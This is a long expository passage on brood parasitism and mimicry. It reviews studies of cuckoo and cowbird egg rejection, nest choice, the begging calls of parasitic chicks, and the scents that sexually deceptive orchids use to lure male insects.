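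The 93.7% figure is uncertain because it depends on 28 cuckoo eggs and on a model that explains only about 30% of the variation in the drongos' decisions. The researchers also found cuckoo eggs in 17.3% of drongo nests, which seems high if drongos accept only one cuckoo egg in sixteen. Perhaps the researchers reached many nests before the drongos had acted, or the prediction is too high. If the prediction is correct, a cuckoo that lays 20 eggs a year will have 1.26 accepted and, after losses to predators, will produce one fledgling about every four years. The contrast with uniform eggs is more reliable than either figure, because both simulations used the same cuckoos.

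### A defence that works in one direction

A host that compares a foreign egg with its own should reject eggs that are too blue as readily as eggs that are too brown. Hanley, Grim and colleagues tested this in *Egg discrimination along a gradient of natural variation in eggshell coloration* (2017). They put one painted egg in each of 52 American robin nests and 82 European blackbird nests. Both species lay blue-green eggs. Some of the painted eggs had colors between blue-green and brown, the range of real birds' eggs, and others had colors along a line from green to purple, which real eggs do not follow.

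According to the fitted model, robins rejected 78% of eggs browner than their own but only 0.4% of bluer ones, while blackbirds rejected 87% of browner eggs and 66% of bluer ones. Where an egg's colour fell between green and purple did not predict rejection in either species.

The robins' rule suits the parasite they face. The brown-headed cowbird's eggs are about 4 JND browner than a robin's, and the robins' rejection threshold was only about 1 JND on the brown side. If no parasite has laid eggs that are too blue, there has been no selection for rejecting them, just as there was none for an upper limit on preferred egg size in the earlier example. The blackbirds' rule is harder to explain, because Hanley and colleagues think blackbirds could meet parasitic eggs on either side of their own colour.

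When a host rejects eggs that differ from its own in only one direction, parasitic eggs can become exaggerated in the other. An egg bluer than any robin's would be a poor copy, but robins would probably accept it. *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* modelled cowbirds whose hosts reject an unusually large egg, and found that the cowbirds' eggs shrank until they were smaller than the hosts' own. Such an overshoot should favour hosts that change their rejection rule, so it might not last. Cowbirds have not evolved blue eggs to exploit robins, perhaps because they also lay in the nests of many other species.

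Some hosts guard both sides. Hanley and colleagues point to a Chinese parrotbill that rejects eggs whether they are too blue or too pale.

### White and blue eggs in parrotbills

The ashy-throated parrotbill is a small songbird of southwestern China and northern Vietnam. In one population, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2010), in *Coevolution in Action*, recorded 313 white clutches, 234 blue and 8 pale blue. Common cuckoos there lay the same three types of egg.

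When the researchers swapped parrotbill eggs between nests, the birds rejected 3 of 33 that matched their own in colour and 28 of 31 that didn't. They treated cuckoo eggs similarly, rejecting 2 of 14 that matched and all 4 that didn't. Cuckoo eggs have about twice the volume of parrotbill eggs, but the parrotbills showed no clear sign of using size to reject them.

Yang and colleagues suggest that both species once laid mostly pale blue eggs. After cuckoos came to match this colour well, parrotbills that laid unusually white or unusually blue eggs would have recognised a pale blue cuckoo egg more easily. Cuckoos would then have come under selection to match either extreme. The researchers note in support that the six most closely related parrotbills all lay blue eggs of some shade, and that white eggs occur only in the two species known to be cuckoo hosts. This history is plausible, but the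 researchers observed only its outcome, not the change itself.

Of the 24 cuckoo eggs that the team found, 19 were in nests where the host eggs matched in colour. This is weak evidence that cuckoos choose matching nests, because rejection by parrotbills could also explain the pattern. If cuckoos laid at random, about 10 of 24 eggs would match, given how common each colour was. If parrotbills then removed 9% of the matching eggs and 90% of the others, about 9 matching eggs and 1 mismatched egg would remain. The observed share of matching eggs, 79%, lies between the 43% expected before any rejection and the 88% expected after it.

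### Do cuckoos choose matching nests?

A cuckoo could improve its match by choosing nests whose eggs resemble its own, without any change in the eggs it lays. In *Experimental evidence that cuckoos choose host nests following an egg matching strategy*, Zhang, Santema and colleagues (2023) tested for this choice while avoiding the effects of rejection. They studied Daurian redstarts in northeastern China, where some females lay blue eggs and others lay pink. The local cuckoos lay pale blue eggs, which redstarts with pink clutches reject more often than those with blue clutches do.

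The researchers placed two extra nest boxes within half a metre of each of 134 active redstart nests. One box held blue redstart eggs and the other pink, and neither had an owner. Cuckoos laid in 22 of these groups of three nests, and 20 of the 22 eggs were in blue clutches. If the cuckoos had picked at random within each group, about 12 would have been in blue clutches.

In *Random egg laying in host nests, rather than egg-matching*, Wang and Liang (2023) objected that redstarts with pink eggs might have thrown out cuckoo eggs before anyone saw them. The researchers checked the boxes only twice a day, and cuckoos usually lay in the afternoon or at dusk. Wang and Liang also asked for video of cuckoos choosing nests.

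Zhang and colleagues' reply, *Differences in the costs and benefits of choosiness may explain variation* (2023), largely answers the first objection. No redstart owned the extra nests, so rejection there was very unlikely, yet cuckoos had laid in 11 blue clutches and only 1 pink one. The video evidence is weaker. Cameras recorded cuckoos at two groups, and both birds looked into more than one nest before laying, but the second laid in a pink clutch although a blue one was available beside it.

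The improvement in the match is modest. Cuckoo eggs differed in colour from blue redstart eggs by 4.8 JND on average and from pink ones by 7.1. Blue clutches made up 58% of the natural nests, so cuckoos laying at random would face an average difference of about 5.8 JND. If 20 of every 22 eggs went into blue clutches, the average would fall to 5.0. Even in the chosen nests, a bird should therefore be able to tell the cuckoo's egg from the redstart's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that redstarts often accept cuckoo eggs anyway because their nest cavities are dark.

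A cuckoo that lays blue eggs could choose a suitable nest by simply preferring blue clutches, without knowing what her own eggs look like. Selection could favour this preference because her eggs survive better in those nests. In a host whose eggs vary continuously, a cuckoo would need a finer comparison with her own eggs.

Studies of other hosts disagree. The Institute of Vertebrate Biology's *Selecting cuckoos* reports that cuckoo eggs matched the clutches they were in better than they matched other clutches available at the time. Antonov, Stokke and colleagues (2012), in *Are Cuckoos Maximizing Egg Mimicry by Selecting Host Individuals*, compared parasitised and unparasitised marsh warbler nests and found no better match in the parasitised ones. Cuckoo finches also appear to lay without regard to the pattern of the prinia's eggs. Zhang and colleagues explain the disagreement by proposing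 that choosing benefits cuckoos only under some conditions. Redstarts have two distinct egg colours, nest close together and don't attack cuckoos, so a cuckoo has time to look around. Where hosts attack, a cuckoo may have to lay within seconds.

### Hosts that accept eggs unlike their own

Common cuckoo eggs are a very poor match for those of the dunnock, a small brown European songbird. Dunnock eggs are plain blue, while the cuckoos that use dunnocks lay white eggs with brown speckles. Mary Caswell Stoddard and Martin Stevens compared cuckoo eggs with those of 11 hosts in *Avian vision and the evolution of egg color mimicry* (2011). According to the University of Cambridge Department of Zoology, the background colours of dunnock eggs and their cuckoos' eggs did not overlap in a model of bird vision. Dunnocks still readily accept the cuckoo eggs. The red-backed shrike rejected foreign eggs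 most strongly of all the hosts, and its eggs overlapped completely in colour with those of its cuckoos.

The other hosts fitted the same trend, with cuckoo eggs closer in colour to host eggs where hosts rejected more. But a correlation across 11 hosts does not establish that rejection caused the match. Cuckoos may have used some hosts for much longer than others, which would have allowed more time for both strong rejection and closely matching eggs to evolve.

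The usual explanation for why dunnocks accept cuckoo eggs that look unlike their own is that cuckoos began using them only recently. The equilibrium explanation, that rejecting eggs would harm hosts more than it helped them, is less convincing for dunnocks than for hosts whose parasites lay closely matching eggs. A speckled white egg among plain blue ones is almost certainly a cuckoo's, even where cuckoos are rare, so a dunnock that removed it would be unlikely to lose its own egg by mistake. Removing it might do other harm, such as breaking the eggs beside it. Dunnocks may also notice the foreign egg without acting on it. *Egg‐Inspection Frequency Predicts Egg Recognition but Not Ejection in a Cuckoo Host* found that, in another host, recognising an egg and throwing it out do not always go together.

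Science Musings (1991) describes experiments by Nick Davies and Michael Brooke in which model eggs fooled birds in Iceland, where no cuckoos breed, more easily than birds of the same species in Britain. This offers some support for lag, because it suggests that hosts become better at rejecting eggs after cuckoos start to parasitise them. The experiments don't show how long dunnocks would take to improve, or whether they have already had enough time.

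### Are parasites only as precise as hosts make them?

The evidence so far suggests that parasitic eggs become only as accurate as the hosts' inspection forces them to be. Dunnocks, scribbles and the size of cuckoo eggs in parrotbill nests all fit this pattern, as do two hosts of the cuckoo finch that Spottiswoode and Stevens compared. They combined several egg traits into one measure of difference and used the lower quartile of the differences that led to rejection as an index of how strict each host was, with lower values meaning stricter hosts. The index was 0.47 for prinias and 0.28 for red-faced cisticolas, another small African warbler. The cisticolas' parasites also laid closer copies, with an average difference from the host's eggs of 0.47, against 0.63 for the prinias' parasites. Although the cisticolas were stricter, the predicted rejection rates for the two hosts were almost the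 same, at 52% and 49%.

The rule works less well within a single host species. *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?* describes earlier work showing that prinias recognise cuckoo finch eggs by colour, marking size and the spread of markings, which are among the traits that differ most between the two species' eggs. If parasites simply became accurate in whatever traits hosts check, cuckoo finches should copy these traits best. Hosts gain most by checking traits that separate their eggs from the parasite's, so they are likely to shift towards checking whatever the parasite currently copies badly. A large mismatch in a trait that hosts check may then mean that the host is ahead for now, not that selection on the parasite is weak.

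Hosts that reject more foreign eggs do not always receive closer copies either. In the population where reed warblers rejected 61.8% of painted eggs, great reed warblers rejected 92.9%, so cuckoos should lay better copies for great reed warblers. *Continuous Variation Rather than Specialization in the Egg Phenotypes of Cuckoos* found a continuum of cuckoo eggs across the two hosts rather than a specialised type for each. If the same cuckoo families use both hosts, improving the match with one could worsen it with the other.

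Nest choice is another exception. Common tailorbirds, hosts of the plaintive cuckoo in Asia, reject nearly all foreign eggs of the wrong type and accept those of the right type. Plaintive cuckoos would gain a great deal by choosing nests with matching eggs, but an experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite found no sign that they do.

Reed warblers reject more eggs where the risk of parasitism is higher, so a shrinking cuckoo population will face more tolerant hosts, and selection for eggs that match the host's will weaken. By contrast, *Brood parasitism and egg recognition in three bunting hosts of the cuckoos* describes Chinese buntings that clearly recognise foreign eggs although cuckoos now rarely parasitise them. The two parasitic eggs found were plain pale blue and looked nothing like the buntings' own. These hosts have a defence against eggs that don't mimic theirs, which is the reverse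 of what lag predicts for dunnocks.

Cuckoos, as well as hosts, can select which parasitic eggs survive. A laying cuckoo removes an egg from the nest, and if another cuckoo has already laid there, that egg may be her rival's. In *Common cuckoo females remove more conspicuous eggs during parasitism*, cuckoos visiting Oriental reed warbler nests preferred to take the more obvious white model eggs. A cuckoo egg that is hard to notice could therefore survive better even if the host never rejected any eggs. But this pressure could favour a dull egg that is hard to see against the nest and still a poor copy of the host's eggs.

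Dunnocks may not yet have had time to evolve rejection. This is consistent with the rule, which concerns how parasites respond to the inspection that hosts carry out now. If dunnocks accept speckled eggs for this reason, mutations that make them reject those eggs should spread, and only then should their cuckoos start to lay bluer ones. If rejection instead does dunnocks more harm than good, the mismatch could last indefinitely. A single survey of egg colours cannot distinguish these cases; that would take repeated rejection tests on dunnocks and a dated series of their cuckoos' eggs like the one from Zambia.

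## Feeding experiments with cuckoo and cowbird chicks

Once a parasitic egg hatches, the host has to decide how much food to bring. Hosts of the common cuckoo feed the chick for about 20 days in the nest and another two weeks after it leaves, and it can grow to six times their weight. Biologists often described the chick as a supernormal stimulus because it has a bright red mouth and calls very fast, but it might instead be imitating something that hosts already feed.

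In *Cuckoo adaptations*, Davies (2011) divides the cuckoo's adaptations into "trickery", which gets it past the host's defences, and "tuning", which matters once the host has accepted it. Mimetic eggs are an example of trickery. Begging for food is mostly tuning, so a chick may succeed without looking or sounding much like a host chick.

### Open mouths and fast calls

Reed warblers feed one cuckoo chick about as often as they feed four chicks of their own. In 1998 Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble tested whether the cuckoo's size was the reason. They replaced warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick, which is about as big as a young cuckoo. The warblers fed it only about as often as they would feed one warbler chick, so size alone did not explain how often they fed cuckoos.

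The chicks' calls differed much more. A lone warbler chick called about 0.3 times a second, a whole brood 3.6 times and a cuckoo 5.6 times. The blackbird and thrush chicks called only about once a second. The researchers then placed a loudspeaker beside these chicks and played the calls of either a cuckoo or a warbler brood. Either recording led the warblers to raise their feeding to the rate at which they fed a cuckoo chick. Both recordings also increased feeding at ordinary warbler nests, but a recording of one warbler chick did not.

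Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation by the common cuckoo*, explained why the cuckoo chick has to call so fast. Reed warblers combine two cues when feeding chicks, the total area of open mouths in the nest and the rate of calling. The cuckoo's single mouth is large but has a smaller area than a whole brood's mouths together, so the chick compensates by calling rapidly.

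A simplified version of this rule shows how faster calling can make up for a smaller mouth area. Suppose the feeding rate depends on the score *F* = *M* + *wC*, where *M* is mouth area measured in warbler mouths, *C* is calls per second and *w* is the weight the parents give to calls. A brood of four making 3.6 calls per second scores 4 + 3.6*w*. If we assume for illustration that the cuckoo's mouth is as large as two warbler mouths, a cuckoo making 5.6 calls per second scores 2 + 5.6*w*. The parents feed both equally, so the two scores must be equal, which makes *w* equal to 1 and both scores 7.6. The cuckoo therefore needs one extra call per second for each warbler mouth it lacks. If it called only as fast as the brood, it would score 5.6, about a quarter less.

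With the same weights, a lone warbler chick scores 1.3 and a blackbird chick with a cuckoo-sized mouth scores 3. Both are far below the brood's 7.6, which agrees with the experiment. But the warblers fed the blackbird about as often as the lone warbler chick, so their real rule can't be exactly this sum.

Kilner measured how chicks begged at different levels of need, and she and Davies counted how often parents brought food. This gave one equation relating need to begging and another relating begging to feeding. In the interview *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999* (Sridhar 2017), Kilner says the equations are in different units and she sees no way to connect them. They therefore can't show whether parents bring exactly as much food as their chicks demand.

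### Why warbler chicks don't call like cuckoos

One reason warbler chicks don't call as fast as a cuckoo chick may be that extra food goes to the whole brood. Suppose faster calling brings four more meals an hour but harms the caller as much as losing two meals would. A lone cuckoo chick gets all four meals, for a net gain of two, while a warbler chick that shares them equally with three siblings gets only one, for a net loss of one.

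Kinship also affects begging. A warbler chick shares half its genes with a full sibling, so if it takes food that a sibling needed, it bears half of that loss in evolutionary terms, whereas a parasite bears none of it. *Begging Behaviour and Host Exploitation in Parasitic Cowbirds* (Dearborn and Lichtenstein, 2002) describes a comparison of bird species by Briskie and colleagues that supports this reasoning. Begging calls were louder in species whose nestmates were less closely related, including non-parasitic species in which chicks in the same nest often have different fathers. Intense begging is therefore not limited to parasites, though they are an extreme case.

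Lichtenstein and Dearborn (2004) raise the simpler possibility that parasites are hungrier. Kilner and Davies (1999), in *How selfish is a cuckoo chick?*, tested this for the common cuckoo. A cuckoo chick grew at about the same rate as a brood of four warbler chicks combined, and more slowly than a blackbird chick of similar size. It needed no more food than the brood, so need alone could not explain why it called faster than the brood did.

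Kilner and Davies also rejected the idea that cuckoos exaggerate their begging to stop hosts from rejecting them. The display changed with hunger and served entirely to get food. Their evidence on whether cuckoos beg selfishly was mixed, because cuckoos asked for more food than a warbler brood relative to one measure of need but not relative to another.

Begging may be a poor guide to hunger even in nests without parasites. In *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*, Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026) studied spotless starlings, whose chicks tend to stretch up to full intensity quickly and then relax, however long they have gone without food. In wild broods, posture and calling together reduced uncertainty about the time since a chick was last fed by less than 5%. If a chick is equally likely to be hungry or fed, a 5% reduction lets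 a parent guess correctly about 63% of the time instead of 50%. The starling result may not apply to reed warblers, since Kilner and colleagues found that mouth area and call rate together were informative about need. But a parent that relies on a weak cue has little basis for detecting a parasite's false signal.

### Does a cuckoo get more than a brood?

The cuckoo chick calls about 19 times as fast as a lone warbler chick but only 1.6 times as fast as a brood, so whether its calling counts as exaggerated depends on the comparison. The comparison with a brood matters more for the host's behaviour, because warblers respond to the nest as a whole when feeding.

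Tomáš Grim and Marcel Honza tested a strict version of the supernormal hypothesis in *Does supernormal stimulus influence parental behaviour of the cuckoo's host?* (2001). This version predicts that a cuckoo gets more care than host young because its signals are exaggerated. They compared the care that reed warblers gave at nests with and without a cuckoo. Such a comparison has to account for chick size, since a larger chick needs more food even if its signals have no special effect.

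Feeding rates give the strict hypothesis little support. Reed warblers and a few other hosts feed a cuckoo no more often than a brood of their own. In the Dutch dunes, cameras at meadow pipit nests between 2019 and 2021 recorded fewer feeds per hour for cuckoos than for pipit broods. By contrast, the herring gulls in Baerends and Drent's experiments clearly preferred a supernormal dummy egg to a real one.

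Hosts might have a higher limit on how much food they bring to four chicks than to one because extra food helps a chick less and less. Parents gain nothing by bringing one chick more than it could ever use, but they can still gain by bringing that amount to a brood. A parasite that signalled like one exceptionally hungry chick might therefore reach the lower limit, while one that sounds like a brood can get more.

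A cuckoo chick does need care for longer than a host brood. In one population, researchers have seen reed warblers desert cuckoo chicks. One explanation is that warblers stop feeding any brood that takes too long or needs too much, which they could do without recognising a cuckoo. This would be a defence against exaggeration itself, as in Holen's model, where hosts reject signals above a threshold. It would also be an exception to the usual view that hosts never reject a common cuckoo chick.

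### Red mouths and false mouths

In *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999) tested whether the cuckoo chick's red mouth is a supernormal stimulus. They reddened the mouths of some robin, dunnock and reed warbler chicks, and the parents gave these chicks no more food than they gave untreated nestmates. Changing the mouth colour of whole reed warbler broods had no effect on feeding either.

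Redness alone does not seem to increase feeding in these hosts. Noble and colleagues acknowledge that mouth colour might matter under other conditions, and the experiment tested only the colours the researchers applied. The reddened mouths may also have looked like a cuckoo's to humans but not to the host birds.

In *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos*, Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues (2011) took bird vision into account when studying Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo. The chick has a bare patch of skin on each wing, coloured like the inside of its mouth. Kilner describes these patches as fake gapes that mimic other nestlings' mouths. Like the common cuckoo chick, the hawk-cuckoo chick has only one real mouth to display in an otherwise empty nest, but it compensates with extra "mouths" instead of extra calls. Earlier work had shown that the patch induces hosts to bring food.

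Tanaka and colleagues used a model of bird vision to compare the wing patches and mouths of hawk-cuckoo chicks with the mouths of chicks of their host, a small songbird called the red-flanked bluetail. The parasite's signals, especially the wing patch, were more visible than the host's. They also differed in hue, mainly because they reflected more ultraviolet light. Because the wing patch differs from a host chick's mouth in both position and colour, it is a poorer copy than cuckoo eggs are of host eggs. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that the extra visibility evolved because nests are dark.

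This fits the theory that responses tend to keep rising when a change adds stimulation, but not when it only shifts stimulation from some receptors to others. A patch that stands out more in a dark nest adds stimulation, while reddening a mouth may mainly shift it. But the calculations show only that the colours could work as a supernormal stimulus. Tanaka and colleagues say that experiments still have to test how hosts respond to the exaggerated colours. One test would reduce only the patch's ultraviolet reflection. If the hosts then fed the chick less, the exaggerated colour would matter as well as the extra mouth.

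### Cowbirds and the tallest chick

Cowbird chicks usually grow up alongside host chicks, so they need the parents to bring food to the nest and then to give it to them rather than to their nestmates. Calls can help get the parents to bring food, but which chick they feed depends more on position and size.

Lichtenstein and Sealy found in 1998 that the height a chick reached while begging best explained how much food it got in yellow warbler nests. This undermines the supernormal hypothesis for brown-headed cowbirds, because a parent that feeds the tallest chick needs no special preference for cowbirds. The cowbird only has to be taller than its nestmates, even if its height is ordinary for a begging chick. For example, a cowbird that reaches 7 centimetres would get the food if the warbler chicks reached 5 and 6, but would go hungry in the nest of a larger host whose chicks reached 9.

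Cowbirds have several advantages in this competition. They need less incubation than most birds their size, so they often hatch first, and a brown-headed cowbird can double its weight in its first 24 hours. Most of its hosts are also smaller. An adult indigo bunting, for example, weighs 14.5 grams, while an adult brown-headed cowbird weighs about 44. Size might also help in another way. In *Brood parasites may use gape size constraints to exploit provisioning rules*, Wiebe (2011) tested this without a parasite by placing one large great tit chick in broods of smaller blue tits.

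Shiny cowbirds, however, do badly in the nests of rufous-bellied thrushes, where hatching early may not make up for the thrush chicks' greater size. Lichtenstein and Dearborn found that cowbirds' begging was no more effective than host chicks'. In a review, Dearborn and Lichtenstein likewise conclude that cowbirds don't always manipulate their hosts successfully and that cowbird chicks' begging can reflect real need.

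Appearance may matter too, but it is hard to separate from size. Adult red-winged blackbirds and northern cardinals are both about as large as brown-headed cowbirds, yet cowbird chicks seem to do better with blackbirds. Size could explain this, because cowbirds and red-winged blackbirds both hatch at 2.3 grams, while cardinals hatch at 3.5. But the cowbird's red mouth also resembles the blackbird's more than the cardinal's orange-red one. Blackbirds are also closely related to cowbirds, so their chicks may beg more similarly. For example, chicks in the blackbird family flutter their wings when very hungry. Cowbird chicks sometimes do this in indigo bunting nests, where the bunting parents appear to ignore it.

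A common cuckoo chick avoids competition by pushing the host's young out of the nest. Kilner, Joah Madden and Mark Hauber found experimentally that cowbird chicks benefit from leaving host chicks in the nest, because they help to attract more food. In indigo bunting nests, Dearborn and Burhans found that the number of host chicks had no effect on a cowbird's growth, but that a second cowbird slowed it markedly. Host chicks therefore do a cowbird little harm if it can easily reach higher than they can, and they may even help it. The cuckoo is so much larger than its hosts that Kilner thinks it would probably starve if it shared the nest.

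A lone parasitic chick has to produce the signals of a whole brood, while one with nestmates loses some of the food they attract. Kilner thinks these drawbacks may be why parasites never receive as much food as their selfishness would lead us to expect.

### Chicks that do resemble the host's young

Some parasitic chicks closely resemble their hosts' own chicks. The screaming cowbird of South America mainly parasitises one species, the bay-winged cowbird, which raises its own young. The chicks of the two species look and sound almost identical until the young parasites can feed themselves, although the adults differ greatly in plumage and calls. Shared ancestry is an unlikely explanation, because DNA evidence suggests that the bay-winged cowbird belongs to a different branch from the parasitic cowbirds. The timing also fits selection by hosts, which would favour the resemblance only while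 the chick depends on them.

The giant cowbird uses seven host species, and its chicks have beak and face colours like those of one group of these hosts, the oropendolas. The chicks lose these colours after they become independent. In Africa, whydah and indigobird chicks grow up alongside the chicks of their finch hosts and mimic the colours and patterns inside those chicks' mouths.

*Visual mimicry of host nestlings by cuckoos* (Naomi Langmore, Stevens and colleagues) describes Australian bronze-cuckoo chicks that resemble their hosts' young. Biologists had expected the evolutionary contest between cuckoos and hosts to stop at the egg stage. Then Kilner and Langmore found that some bronze-cuckoo hosts reject the chicks, which Kilner calls "a complete shock at the time". As with eggs, cuckoo chicks resemble the host's young where hosts reject odd ones. Hosts of the common cuckoo usually accept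 its chick, which looks nothing like a young warbler. But rejection can't explain every close copy, since hosts could also favour familiar-looking chicks by feeding them more.

Rivers (2014) reports that specialist parasites tend to mimic the begging of their host's young, while generalists use a display that works on a wider range of hosts. The shiny cowbird has 214 recorded host species, so its chicks could not mimic the young of all of them at once. Rivers also notes that few studies testing whether parasites exaggerate their begging have compared them with closely related birds that raise their own young, so some of the difference between parasite and host could come from ancestry rather than parasitism.

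### Do the calls work on other species?

If a parasitic chick's begging calls exploit a rule that many birds share, they should also work on species that the parasite never uses as hosts. Ros Gloag and Alex Kacelnik tested this in 2013 with recorded calls of shiny cowbird chicks. According to *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, the recordings increased feeding by both house wrens, a host species, and great tits, a non-host. Great tits live in Europe and Asia and shiny cowbirds in the Americas, so the tits' response can't result from past parasitism.

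The calls of common cuckoo chicks can also increase feeding by birds that are not their normal hosts. In 2021 Donglai Li and Mark Hauber played the calls to red-winged blackbirds in North America, where common cuckoos do not normally breed. The blackbirds made more feeding trips and brought more food than when they heard the calls of brown-headed cowbirds, which do parasitise them. A call that evolved to sound like a whole brood may be a stronger stimulus than the call of a chick that shares its nest with the host's young.

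Barn swallows in northeastern China, where cuckoos rarely parasitise them, responded differently. An earlier survey there found no cuckoo eggs or chicks in 349 swallow nests, while cuckoos had parasitised 62 of 373 nests of the Oriental reed warbler, the cuckoos' main local host. Li Tian and colleagues (2025) fixed a speaker within 30 centimetres of swallow nests when the chicks were 12 to 13 days old and filmed the parents for an hour per treatment. They first left the speaker silent, then played in random order the calls of swallow chicks, of cuckoo chicks from warbler nests and, in 2023 only, of a cuckoo chick from a swallow nest. They tested 17 nests in 2019, 28 in 2021 and up to 48 in 2023.

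Males brought food less often during both types of cuckoo call than during swallow calls or silence. Females fed less only when they heard cuckoos from warbler nests, and even this effect disappeared when the researchers calculated feeds per chick. Tian and colleagues suggest that males may be more sensitive to calls because the song-control regions of their brains are larger. Females might also have worked harder to make up for their mates' reduced feeding, which would hide an effect of the calls.

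The treatment using a cuckoo from a swallow nest provides weak evidence because the researchers played recordings of the same chick at all 45 nests. That chick was about 20 days old, compared with 12 days for the cuckoos from warbler nests, and had been recorded on a mobile phone. Its effect could come from its age, the recording or its individual voice. The recordings of cuckoos from warbler nests are better evidence because they came from ten nests.

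The cuckoo recordings were also about 3.5 to 6 decibels quieter than the swallow calls. This could explain why parents brought less food during cuckoo calls than during swallow calls, but not why they brought less than during silence. A larger problem is that playing swallow calls did not make females feed more, and its effect on males was not significant in either of the separate analyses by period. If a swallow's own begging calls don't clearly increase feeding, the experiment is a poor test of whether cuckoo calls could. The drop in feeding during cuckoo calls may have been a reaction to an unfamiliar noise near the nest. A recording of some harmless bird's chicks would have helped to test this.

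The playbacks suggest that the calls affect a fairly wide range of species, but not all. Even a host that responds fully to a chick's begging can bring the wrong food. Cowbird chicks need insects and other arthropods, so they die in the nests of cedar waxwings, which mainly feed their young fruit, and of house finches, which feed them seeds. Cowbirds nevertheless parasitised 24.4% of house finch nests in one Canadian study.

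### Chicks that learn which calls work

A cuckoo chick can change its calls, whereas an egg's colour is fixed once it is laid. Butchart, Kilner and colleagues (2003) compared common cuckoo chicks in the nests of reed warblers, great reed warblers, dunnocks and meadow pipits. The four hosts' own chicks had different call notes, but the cuckoos' notes did not vary to match them. The cuckoos did call faster in dunnock nests.

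Joah Madden and Nick Davies showed in 2006 that cuckoo chicks raised by different hosts develop different begging calls through experience, and that this difference increases the food hosts bring. Cuckoos therefore don't need to have evolved a separate inherited call for each host, because a chick can adjust its calls to the host feeding it.

The process is clearer in Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, whose usual host is the superb fairy-wren. Newly hatched bronze-cuckoos call like fairy-wren chicks whichever host's nest they hatch in. When researchers moved cuckoo eggs into the nests of another host, the buff-rumped thornbill, the chicks' calls first became more variable and then quickly came to resemble those of thornbill chicks. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* (2021) describes changes in both the length and the frequency range of the calls. The researchers concluded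 that the host parents shape the calls, because a chick tries variations and repeats the ones that bring more food.

This process resembles the way hosts select cuckoo eggs, since both involve variation followed by feedback from the host, but it takes days instead of generations. It also lets one parasite match several hosts, which should weaken selection for separate races specialised on single hosts. The two processes can work together, since the bronze-cuckoo inherits a copy of its main host's call and needs to change it only if it hatches in another host's nest.

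Not every cuckoo seems to adjust this well. *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* (2026) found that young Levaillant's cuckoos with their main host, the brown babbler, gave calls much like those of young babblers. The calls of those with secondary hosts showed little or no similarity to those of the hosts' young. An inherited call that fits only the main host would explain this, though the sample was uneven, with brown babblers supplying the most calls.

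Learning could be especially useful with a host that cuckoos have only recently begun to use, as may be true of dunnocks. Eggs that look more like the host's would take many generations to evolve, but a cuckoo chick in a dunnock's nest could learn within days which calls bring the most food.

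## Chemical studies of orchids that imitate female insects

Unlike a cuckoo chick, which can adjust its calls within days, an orchid cannot adjust its scent to the males that visit it, so its match to a female insect improves only over generations. Scent is the most important part of this match. According to Vereecken (2011), males keep approaching flowers hidden behind mesh or velvet that lets the scent through, and they try to mate with small plastic beads that carry a synthetic copy of the scent. Chemists can therefore compare the scents of flower and female compound by compound, then test on wild males which differences matter.

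### Finding the attractant

A flower can give off hundreds of volatile compounds, and early attempts to identify those that attract male insects failed. *Speciation, pattern recognition and the maximization of pollination*, a review of research on *Ophrys*, explains that biologists first had to learn what was in the female's scent to know what to look for in the flower.

Researchers soak flowers and female insects in solvent and pass each extract through a gas chromatograph, which releases the compounds one at a time. Part of the flow goes to a chemical detector, and part passes over a male's antenna connected to electrodes. If the voltage changes as a compound emerges, the male can smell it. In one species of mining bee, the males' antennae responded to 16 compounds that occur both in the females and in the early spider orchid, which the males pollinate.

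An antenna's response does not show how a male will behave, so researchers synthesise the shared compounds, put them on a dummy and count responses in the field. Ryan Phillips and colleagues did this for an Australian orchid in *Pollination by sexual deception via pro‐pheromone mimicry*. In three-minute trials, they counted males that only approached, males that landed, and males that landed and tried to mate, which they recognised by repeated probing with the tip of the abdomen. They moved the dummy at least ten metres between trials because males soon avoid places where they have been deceived. Dummies carrying only solvent drew no response in 12 trials.

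### One compound or a fixed blend

*Chiloglottis* is a genus of about 30 species of small orchids, most of them in eastern Australia. Thynnine wasps pollinate them. According to *Conserved pigment pathways underpin the dark insectiform floral structures*, the flower's lip carries a dark cluster of swellings, called the callus, which releases the scent and also looks and feels like a female wasp.

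The attractants are unusual compounds that chemists named chiloglottones after the orchids. Wong, Amarasinghe and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence for the Involvement of Fatty Acid Biosynthesis and Degradation*, describe three orchids that use them. *C. trapeziformis* and *C. valida* each use only chiloglottone 1 but attract different wasps. A third orchid, which looks almost identical to *C. valida*, uses a blend of chiloglottones 1 and 2. Its callus contained on average 73 nanograms of the first and 1,007 of the second, a ratio of about 1 to 14.

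The first two orchids grow mostly in different areas, so the same compound can attract different pollinators to each. Their specificity therefore depends partly on which wasps live nearby. *Chiloglottis* species that grow together use different compounds or different combinations of compounds.

Hammer orchids, another Australian group, can be highly specific in which wasps they attract. The flower's lip is a hinged decoy of a female wasp, and a wasp that grips it must swing it on its hinge to pollinate the flower. Weinstein, Bohman and colleagues (2022), in *Three Chemically Distinct Floral Ecotypes in Drakaea livida*, found that one species of hammer orchid consists of three forms, each of which attracts a different species of thynnine wasp. Within any one population, all the flowers they tested attracted the same wasp species.

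The team carried flowers of the other two forms into the range of the wasp *Zaspilothynnus dilatatus*. No males approached them in 29 trials. Local flowers then attracted 60 males at the same sites, so the wasps had been present. Among 347 flower extracts, compounds that a wasp species could detect with its antennae occurred only in flowers that attracted that species. This doesn't prove that each compound attracts wasps, since the only evidence for some was that the antennae responded to them.

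*Ophrys* orchids mostly exploit bees, using blends of common waxy hydrocarbons, but the mirror orchid, *Ophrys speculum*, exploits a wasp, using unusual acids. Some of these acids exist in two mirror-image forms. *Pollinator attraction in a sexually deceptive orchid by means of unconventional chemicals* reports that the orchid and the female wasp contain the same acids with the same proportions of mirror-image forms, and that the attraction depends primarily on this match. The overall blend matters less and differs significantly between the flower and the wasp.

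Orchids match different insects with different chemicals, and a flower's chemistry changes when its pollinator does. Selection by males explains this pattern. Chance does not, although it can produce a single match, such as a beer bottle's resemblance to one beetle.

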